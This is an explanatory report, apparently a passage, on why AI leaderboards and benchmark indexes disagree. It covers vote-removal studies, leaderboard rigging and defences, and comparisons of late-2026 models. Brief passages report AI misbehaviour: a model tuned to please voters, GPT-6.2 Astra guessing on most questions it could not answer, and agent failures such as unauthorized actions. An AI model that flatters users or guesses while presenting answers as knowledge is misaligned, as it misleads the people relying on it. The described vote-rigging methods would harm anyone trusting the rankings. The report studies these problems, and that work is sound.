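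Collecting fresh votes does not correct for a model being tuned to please voters. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, visitors would presumably have kept voting for its long, cheerful answers, and its score would still have been high when Arena eventually removed the tag. Style control removes part of that advantage. The written confirmation is meant to stop a company from releasing a different model from the one listed, but the policy requires it only for models listed before their public release.

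A forecasting question that closes a few days after a launch can therefore resolve on a score that still includes several points due to luck. The tag warns traders about this, but it doesn't show how many variants the company tested or how many of the votes are fresh. Traders would need both numbers to estimate how far the score is likely to fall.

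## How few votes it takes to change the leader

When two models are almost tied for first place on Arena's text leaderboard, a handful of votes can decide which one leads, even though the leaderboard uses millions. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched a public set of 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest group whose removal would put a different model first. They found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough.

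Both votes were surprising losses for a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. One visitor had asked how to package Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. The other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Both winners ranked far below GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, a much later OpenAI model, it judged GPT-4's clearly better both times. Without these two losses, the January version overtook the one from November 2023. (The paper contradicts itself on which version led at the start, but removing a model's losses can only have helped it.)

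### Finding the most influential votes

There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from 57,477, far too many to refit the scores for each. Huang and colleagues instead estimate every vote's influence from a single fit. Each vote normally has a weight of 1, and removing it means lowering that weight to 0. They use calculus to find how fast the scores change as the weight begins to fall, then assume that this rate stays the same until the weight reaches 0.

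If the other models' scores stay fixed, removing a vote has roughly this effect:

change in a model's score ≈ 174 × (p − h) / S

As before, p is the predicted probability that the model wins a battle. S is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all its battles. Suppose a model has 3,000 battles and p × (1 − p) averages 0.2, so S is 600. Removing a loss in a battle that it had an 80% chance of winning raises its score by 0.23 points, while removing a loss to an equal opponent raises it by only 0.15. On these assumptions, removing two surprising losses raises the score by about half a point, so the two GPT-4 versions must have been practically tied.

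The full calculation also lets the other models' scores change. Huang and colleagues sort the votes by their estimated effect on the gap between two models, remove the most influential ones, and refit the scores exactly, so any change of leader they report is real. They can still miss a smaller set of votes that would change the leader, because some votes have a large effect only when removed together.

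| Data | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, text | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

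Sports rankings can be just as fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team the same formula ranked first in NBA history.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because experts judged the answers and its 80 questions were carefully designed. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench was also fairly robust with a language model as the judge. The size of the lead matters too. When Huang and colleagues removed all the second-placed model's battles from Arena's text data, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. It took 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place.

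Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader. In 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of Arena's text votes, about 575 at a time, the same model stayed first 77 times. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. The two-vote result therefore depends on which votes are removed.

Confidence intervals partly reveal this fragility. Under the older ranking rule, which lets models share first place, it took the removal of 29 votes to change the group at the top of the text data, still only 0.05% of the votes. A swap between two leading models matters little to a reader who treats them as tied, but it can decide whether a contract based on raw rank pays out.

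The percentages also make the rankings look more fragile than they are, because most of the votes in the total have little effect on which model is first. By the arithmetic above, removing about 85 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins against equal opponents would erase the seven-point lead it held in November 2026. Those votes are 0.001% of all the votes on the leaderboard, but 2% of Carbon's own.

### Reversing and adding votes

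*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the search to reversed and added votes. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader, with changes limited to 5% of the votes.

| Data | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, text, judged by a language model | 9 | 6 | 21 |
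| Arena, images | 50 | 25 | None found |
| Arena, web development | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench, judged by experts | 92 | 46 | None found |

Changing the leader usually takes about half as many reversed votes as removed votes, because reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

These counts are upper limits. Huang and colleagues had already changed the leader by removing two votes instead of five in the same text data, and 18 instead of 179 in the web development data. The "none found" entries are also doubtful. An added loss lowers a leader's score about as much as a removed win, so 5% of the votes should have been more than enough to change the leader. The search probably failed because it had too few different votes to choose from.

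Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower of two neighbouring models must overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlap. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in Arena's text data, this took 19 removals, compared with two to swap their order. Across the datasets, the stricter test took 13 times as many changes on average.

### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

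A leader can also lose first place because another model joins the leaderboard, even if no existing vote changes. Suppose models A and B have met in 100 battles, and A won 52. With only these two models, A scores 1007 and B scores 993. Now a third model, C, joins and battles each of them 100 times.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52 | 48 |
| A against C | 55 | 45 |
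| B against C | 70 | 30 |

A now has 107 wins in 200 battles, B has 118 and C has 75. The Bradley-Terry fit to these totals gives scores of 1017 for A, 1043 for B and 941 for C. B has gone from 14 points behind A to 26 points ahead, although voters still prefer A when they compare the two directly.

This happens because B beats C unusually often. If a single strength score explained every matchup, adding C would change the order of A and B only by chance. Adding a second model identical to C would widen B's lead over A to about 47 points.

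When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks competitors by their total wins. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. An extra candidate with no chance of winning can change the result of a Borda election.

In a public dataset of about 100,000 old Arena votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out a whole family, such as all the Claude models, moved other models by up to four places. Part of that movement comes from having fewer votes. But for 38% of the models, including or leaving out one other model gave a bigger boost than removing the same number of random votes could.

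Oyarhoseini and colleagues found larger shifts in the 57,477-vote dataset. Removing the most influential model took out 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. Five places in the top ten changed. The most influential models were usually those that had faced many different opponents. Deleting an old model's results could therefore affect the ranking more than thousands of ordinary votes.

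### Manipulation by voters and companies

Nobody in the examples so far tried to cheat. Two papers from January 2025 each used a copy of about 1.7 million Arena votes to examine what would happen if somebody did.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Arena's developers, showed that software could recognize a chosen model from its answers more than 95% of the time. A manipulator could then vote for that model whenever it appeared. In a simulation, 696 such votes moved an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first. Because Arena chooses which models answer, getting those votes took about 45,000 prompts.

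Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, pointed out that votes on battles between two other models can also change a model's rank, because all the scores are linked. With 20,000 dishonest votes, a typical model in their test rose about ten places when the manipulator used every battle, but only about four when the manipulator used just the battles that included the model. Some gains took only hundreds of votes. Most of these models were in the crowded middle of the table, where a few points can move a model several places.

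Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation in November 2026. In strategic voting, people vote against their real opinion to help a model. In strategic prompting, they vote honestly but ask mainly for things the model they favour does well. In strategic nomination, someone enters extra models that the favoured model beats more easily than its rivals do.

| Method | Largest gain |
|---|---|
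| Strategic voting | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | 45 places |

The gain of 45 places in a table of 55 models isn't typical. Only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined method, whereas 23 did so with strategic voting alone. Fleisig and colleagues did not combine all three methods.

Strategic prompting may be the hardest kind of manipulation to call cheating. For example, Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th after the researchers added more battles with Hungarian prompts. Each of those votes could be a sincere judgement of two Hungarian answers, but the ranking would still mislead most readers because few of them need a model for Hungarian.

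The voting and prompting tests behind these gains allowed up to 10,000 extra votes, about 10% of the dataset, and the nomination test allowed ten extra models. Fleisig and colleagues found that the votes needed grow roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Moving a model two or three places took up to 2% of the votes, which would be about 185,000 on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Arena's smaller leaderboards would take far fewer. A new model with only a few thousand votes is also easier to move than you would expect from the size of the whole leaderboard.

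### Defences and what they cost

Arena added its filter for unusual voting patterns in September 2025 to discard arbitrary votes, which are unrelated to the quality of the answers. Such votes can change the rankings even when nobody intends to manipulate them. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move models by up to five places. Arena's changelog doesn't give the filter's threshold or the number of votes it removes.

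*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes one way to build such a filter. The site first uses past votes to estimate the probability P that an ordinary visitor would cast each vote. For a visitor with votes x₁ to xₙ, it then calculates:

T = −2 × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + … + log P(xₙ)]

Unusual votes make T large. To check a visitor, the site simulates many ordinary visitors who cast the same number of votes. It flags the real visitor if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as large. This threshold also flags about one in a hundred honest visitors, and those with unusual tastes are the most likely to be flagged.

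The test caught simulated manipulators who voted at random when their favoured model was absent, but it missed those who followed the public ranking in such battles. The paper's proposed fix is to publish slightly false scores, which would expose voters who follow them. But false scores would also mislead every honest reader.

Min and colleagues tried discarding individual votes that went against a strong favourite. Even the strictest version of this filter left their manipulated models six or seven places higher than they should have been. Worse, the filter favours whichever model already leads. If a model wins 75% of its battles against another in honest voting, and the filter discards every loss by a model whose predicted chance of winning is above 70%, the new votes will show it winning every time. The filter might also discard the two surprising losses that decided first place in Huang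 and colleagues' data, although those votes could well have been sincere.

Other defences make manipulation more expensive. The developers' paper estimated that it would cost about $440 without any protection, mostly for building the software that recognizes a model. If Arena ignored or discounted prompts that people had already used, each prompt would cost a manipulator about $2.20, and the 45,000 prompts in the Gemini example would cost about $99,000. That would deter a hobbyist but perhaps not a company with a model to launch. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote. It was also adding logins, although people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous.

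Strategic nomination needs a different defence, because the voters are honest. Arena could stop anyone from entering many similar models at once, but ordinary product lines also contain similar models. For example, six of the top ten models on 22 November 2026 were Claude models.

Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With their best setting, the largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to eight, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Even without manipulation, the setting reversed the order of about 3% of all pairs of models. Elections in the Pacific provide some support for the idea. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, while Nauru uses a version that similarly favours top choices, and the same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru.

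To counter strategic prompting, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. That would limit the effect of submitting many Hungarian prompts, but it could also make Hungarian count as much as English. Huang and colleagues would rather improve the votes, by asking people how confident they are and sending specialist prompts to qualified judges. That would probably make close rankings more stable, but Arena would give up the quick, open voting that lets it collect millions of votes.

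### Whether anyone has manipulated the live ranking

All of these results come from changing copies of stored votes and fitting the scores again. Fleisig and colleagues say they left the live rankings alone for ethical reasons. The exact numbers don't carry over to the current leaderboard, because these studies generally weight every battle equally, whereas Arena has reweighted battles by pair since July 2025 and has added several filters.

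In January 2025 Arena said, in a note in its developers' joint paper, that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. None of the five studies, including the two from 2026, documents a real case. This is only weak evidence that manipulation hasn't happened, because a careful manipulator's votes would look much like anyone else's.

Companies and traders have a motive to manipulate the vote, since a high rank helps a company promote its model and traders bet millions of dollars on who will lead. But a search for influential votes can't show why people cast them. To find out, someone would have to check whether the same accounts kept favouring the same models, and only Arena has the full voting records.

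## How GPT-6.2 Astra ranked by its maker's claims, by an index and by votes

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". That same day, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an index, ranked Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Arena added Astra to its text leaderboard two days later, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's changelog. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led that leaderboard, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

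### The results OpenAI chose to publish

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports these claims from OpenAI's page:

| Test | What it covers | OpenAI's claim for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in several steps | 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Legal assignments | More than double Fable 5.2's pass rate, at about a sixth of the cost |
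| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | A new high, nine points above GPT-6 Astra |
| Vals Science Index | Biological data and simulated experiments | A new high |

The only rival in these comparisons is Fable 5.2. That was a fair choice if OpenAI saw it as the strongest competitor, but readers can't use these results to compare Astra with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was leading Arena at the time.

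OpenAI also said it believed Astra was the best model in the world for scientists. This is narrower than its claim in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the previous version "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Outside results only partly support the narrower claim. Artificial Analysis found that Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science but came second to Fable 5.2 on CritPt, a test of reasoning in physics, so a biologist with data to process and a theoretical physicist might reasonably choose different models.

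More than doubling a pass rate could be a smaller gain than a 5.5-point lead, even though it sounds better. On a very hard test, a rise from 4% to 9% more than doubles the rate but adds only five points.

OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam exclude nine tasks on which a second model, called a fallback model, took over. On a test of 100 tasks, for example, a model that completes 40, fails 51 and is replaced by the fallback model on nine scores 44% if those nine are excluded and 40% if they count as failures. The exclusion may well inflate Fable 5.2's score, in which case Astra's lead is larger than it looks. But a customer still benefits when the fallback model completes a task, and neither way of counting gives Anthropic credit for that.

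### Effort, tools and price

A claim about score or cost needs to include the model's reasoning effort setting. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) tried both generations of Astra at three effort settings on his usual informal test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle.

| Effort setting | Cost with GPT-6 Astra | Cost with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ |
| xHigh | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ |
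| Max | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ |

The new model was cheaper at the two lower settings but 40% more expensive at the highest, even though OpenAI had cut its prices by 20%. One drawing is a tiny sample, but it shows how someone could describe the new model as either cheaper or more expensive than the old one, depending on the setting.

Willison also notes that Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If Astra did the tasks in Agents' Last Exam at 5% of Fable 5.2's cost, nearly all of the difference must come from the number of tokens used. Fable 5.2 would have used roughly twenty times as many if the two models had a similar mix of input and output. The ratio could be very different at other effort settings.

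A model's score also depends on the software around it. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. R&D World reports that the model did so with an OpenAI-specific adapter, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts that score with a figure of 63% from the test's organizers.

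Both scores can be right. OpenAI's customers may care most about what the model can do with OpenAI's own software. But the lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, unless every rival also had an adapter made for it.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

An outside tester can avoid some of these problems by running every model on the same tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version of its Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, combines nine tests. AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf cover office work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 cover computing and software, while Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt cover science. AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond test knowledge and reasoning, and none of the nine tests everyday conversation.

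Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 57 points on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher, at about 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. These scores are for each model's highest effort setting. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 57, matching September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

Astra placed second overall, but its results varied considerably by test. It came second to Fable 5.2 on CritPt, on HLE-Diamond and on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, and first on Terminal-Bench-Science. On Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, Astra did no better than its predecessor. Sol lost three points there, mainly because it dropped 14 points on a single test, where it left key facts out of its answers more often than the previous Sol had.

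AA-Omniscience also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. At maximum effort, Astra guessed in 59% of such cases. A buyer who needs a model to admit ignorance might reject Astra for that reason, whatever its place in the index.

The scoring rule of a single test can also widen or narrow a gap. GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. It uses 100 PDFs and 1,275 marking criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, a gap of seven points. If each PDF has one task with about 13 criteria, and a model is equally likely to meet each of them independently, then:

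GPT-6 Astra: 0.917^12.75 ≈ 0.332

Claude Fable 5.1: 0.900^12.75 ≈ 0.262

On these assumptions, Astra met about 92% of the criteria and Fable 5.1 about 90%. If the test gave partial credit, the seven-point gap would shrink to less than two points. All-or-nothing marking makes sense for a contract review in which one missed exclusion ruins the work, but it exaggerates the difference for someone who will check the output.

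### Versions of the index

The index's tests change over time. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 as an average of ten benchmarks, with harder business tasks replacing knowledge tests on which the best models scored near the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led that version with 51 points. Version 4.2 added GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase in early September 2026, and the index had reached version 5 by November.

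A score of 62 on version 5 is not 11 points better than a score of 51 on version 4.0. A forecaster asked in the spring whether any model would pass 60 by December had to predict both the models and the next set of tests.

The order of the models can also change with the version of the index. According to noze, OpenAI's tables in early September put GPT-6 Astra fourth on the Intelligence Index. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had it tied for first with Fable 5.1. The release of version 4.2 in between could explain the difference, though OpenAI may also have used an early result for its own model.

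### An example with two models and three benchmarks

Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, gives scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on three well-known tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 87.8 | +9.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6 | 52.6 | +12.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2 | 65.0 | −7.8 |

An index made of these three tests could use many sets of weights. Here are three, with the weights in the same order as the tests:

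| Weights | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 73.1 | 68.5 | Astra, by 4.7 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 60.9 | 58.8 | Astra, by 2.1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 66.8 | 67.1 | Fable 5.1, by 0.3 |

Suppose Humanity's Last Exam has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally. Astra's average lead on those two is 10.9 points, so its overall lead is:

10.9 × (1 − w) − 7.8 × w

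This reaches zero when w is 10.9/18.7, or about 58%. Fable 5.1 leads only if Humanity's Last Exam counts for more than that. Few people would give one test out of three so much weight, so Astra's lead on these tests is fairly robust.

The choice of tests matters more than the weights here. Adding a second knowledge test with a result like that of Humanity's Last Exam would cut Astra's lead under equal weights from 4.7 points to 1.6, and with two more such tests Fable 5.1 would lead. One could also justify leaving out FrontierMath, because Astra is near the maximum score and, as Zeeb points out, OpenAI funded the benchmark's development.

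Equal weights don't give tests equal influence either. If the leading models score between 96% and 98% on one test and between 20% and 60% on another, the second test will determine almost the whole ranking. A publisher can correct for this by dividing each test's scores by their spread, but then a two-point difference on the first test counts as much as a 40-point difference on the second.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index handles difficulty

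The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, doesn't average scores at all. It estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, from one large set of results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the approach comes from educational testing, where item response theory makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In its usual form, the formula is:

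expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope s sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a benchmark replacing one opponent.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has 165, and both have a slope of 0.15. Model X has taken only the easy one and scored 95%. Model Y has taken only the hard one and scored 40%. Solving the formula for C gives 159.6 for X and 162.3 for Y, so Y ranks as more capable although its score is less than half of X's.

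The difficulties in this example are invented. Epoch AI estimates the real ones from the scores of models that have taken several of the same benchmarks. If the same models score 90% on one test and 30% on another, the second test gets a higher estimated difficulty. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it includes a model in the general index.

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It says it may revisit those reference points, so a forecasting question about a particular score should specify the version of the scale.

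Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The ranges are a few points wide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, has a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3 in Epoch AI's data.

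That makes small leads hard to interpret. Before the November releases, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, two points equal about seven weeks of progress. Lee also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Subject scores use the same scale as the general index, so GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results were what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

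*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models now hold the top two places in the general index. They also lead the Artificial Analysis index.

Epoch AI's method does not require anyone to weight the benchmarks, but someone still has to choose them. If half of them were about mathematics, a model unusually good at mathematics would get a high general score. The formula also gives each model a single number for capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can therefore get a low score even if it is the best available in its field.

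### How Arena redefined its agent indexes

Arena publishes indexes as well as votes. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as a command line. The ranking uses signals from real sessions, including whether people download the files an agent makes or express disapproval. Between September and November, Arena changed how it defined several of the signals.

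| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The steerability score begins to count every turn that Arena can judge, instead of only the turns after a user's correction |
| 8 October | Arena opens an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorized actions |
| 12 October | "Bash Recovery", the time taken to recover from a command-line error, becomes "Bash Reliability", the number of errors per command |
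| 17 November | The Alignment Index starts using AI judges from several companies, and flags a session only if most of them agree |
| 18 November | A new Agent Arena Index arrives with six narrower ones, and Arena retires the signal for calls to tools that don't exist |

The steerability change is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose two models each take 1,000 turns. Model A makes 100 mistakes and fixes 80 of them as soon as the user complains. Model B makes 20 mistakes and fixes 14. Under the old definition, A leads by 80% to 70%. If the score is simply the share of turns that need no correction, B leads by 98% to 90%. (Arena's actual formula also counts repeated corrections more heavily.)

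The new definition is clearly better, because most people prefer an agent that makes fewer mistakes. But it could reverse the ranking of two models overnight even if neither had changed. Arena wrote that many models had shifted after the command-line change. A question written in August about who would lead either signal on 31 October would have resolved on a different measure from the one its author intended.

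The change to the Alignment Index had less effect on ranks. The judges began to read every sampled session in full instead of relying on users to object, and measured failure rates generally rose. The rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement. The change probably would not have altered the answer to a question about which model ranked first, but it might have altered the answer to one about whether a model's failure rate would stay below 5%.

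Arena also fixed a flaw that let a model's score fall when stronger rivals raised the average. For example, a model ten points above an average of 50 would be only five points above it once the average rose to 55. Arena now measures scores against a fixed set of established models, so new arrivals no longer have this effect.

Astra entered the Agent Arena Index on 18 November, the day Arena introduced these changes. Measuring how much OpenAI had improved since September would therefore require both models' scores under the new definition. Arena promised to recalculate past scores to reflect the steerability and command-line changes, and to publish the results.

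### Tests that models have nearly finished or may have seen

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years, though ARC-AGI-3 was saturated faster. R&D World reports that when the test came out, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, along with FrontierMath Tier 4 and a computer-security test called ExploitBench.

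Saturation shrinks the gap between models' scores. By the Epoch index's formula, a model with a capability of 160 should score 95.3% on the easy benchmark in the earlier example, and one with 170 should score 98.9%. On the hard benchmark, they should score 32% and 68%. The ten-point difference in capability represents more than eight months of recent progress, but it changes the score by only 3.6 percentage points on the easy benchmark, compared with 36 on the hard one. Two publishers who use tests of different difficulty can therefore disagree about whether two models are nearly equal or far apart.

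Contamination, the leak of test material into training data, can also raise a score. On ExploitBench, models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and descriptions of those flaws may have been online for years. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI acknowledged the concern and built a new version of the test from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. The model's score fell to 39% on that version, according to noze.

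Some of that 61-point drop may have come from the newer flaws being harder to exploit, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of contamination, unless the newer flaws were easier. OpenAI deserves credit for running the second test when it could have stopped after scoring 100%.

The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx in November 2026, partly to get away from saturated tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe it as 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. When GDPx launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 had 16.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%.

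If every task counts equally, Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 comes to about six tasks, so a second run could plausibly reverse the order. OpenAI also led a second version of the table that SemiAnalysis published. This version leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task, and gives partial credit for the hardest legal and financial tasks. Kan and colleagues say either version could be called correct, since a refusal makes a model less useful but doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

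### Why Astra did worse on Arena

Astra was outside the top ten on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November. The model in tenth place scored 1501, so Astra scored at most that, at least 26 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Astra had been on the leaderboard for only three days. If it had little more than the 1,000 votes that Arena requires, its score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, and its true place could have been inside the top ten.

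Uncertainty can't explain all of the disagreement between the rankings. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index and was also ahead of Carbon on the Epoch index and GDPx. But it was seventh or eighth on Arena. Carbon's interval on Arena lay entirely above Fable 5.2's, so Arena's voters really did prefer Carbon.

Kan and colleagues offer one explanation. They saw many people on social media criticizing Astra and praising Gemini 4 Neon, which some called the best model in the world, although it came sixth on GDPx. They think such opinions reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, because few of these people give models problems hard enough to reveal their limits. Kan and colleagues themselves found OpenAI's newest models very unpleasant to use.

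This fits what Arena measures. Any leading model can handle most of the requests Arena's visitors make, so clarity and tone may decide many of the votes. However, Kan and colleagues have an interest in the matter, since they sell research and want GDPx to succeed. A model's pleasant manner is also a real advantage for anyone who works with it all day.

Human judging alone doesn't explain Astra's low place. AA-3D, another test from Artificial Analysis, also uses human preferences, but people judge interactive 3D scenes instead of written answers. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 was first on 10 November, with an interval from 1246 to 1297 around its score. A week later Astra had 1318, a lead of 47 points over Fable 5.2. The kind of output being judged therefore seems to matter at least as much as the use of human judges.

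### The November leaders side by side

| Measure | Date in November 2026 | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text (default table) | 22 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Arena, creative writing | 22 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| CritPt v2, physics reasoning | 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
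| AA-3D, interactive scenes | 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| AA-Robotics, robot control | 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
| GDPx, difficult professional tasks | 26 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |

OpenAI could truthfully say that Astra led on scientific research tasks, Anthropic that Fable 5.2 led the broadest index, and Google that Carbon ranked first in votes by Arena's visitors. These rankings measure different qualities, not one quality imperfectly. Google's models were not near the top of the harder tests, and the gaps are too consistent to be chance.

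Which model is best can also depend on price. Artificial Analysis plots each model's score against its cost per task and marks the models that no cheaper model can match, which economists call the Pareto frontier. In November these were mostly OpenAI models, with a few from Anthropic and Meta. The cost per task hardly matters to someone who needs one difficult proof, but for a firm with a million routine documents to process, the best choice might be Sol, which isn't first on any ranking in the table.

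A model can also rank first and still not be good enough for a particular job. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

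## How Claude Fable 5 raised the question of what counts as the same model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later because of US export controls, and brought it back on 1 July with a new safety filter. The model kept its name, but some of the requests it had answered before now went to an older model. It was unclear whether votes from before the suspension still applied, and whether Fable 5 could be the best model while nobody could use it. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Arena's changelog.

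| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 10 June | Arena adds Fable 5 to its text leaderboard and four others |
| 12 June | The US government restricts access to both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 15 June | Arena adds Fable 5 to its search leaderboard |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
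| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 for its customers |
| 12 July | Arena limits Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast from 1 July |

### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 automatically passed some requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. So customers were using a combination of two models from the start. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested that combination and put it first on its index with 64.9 points, about five ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

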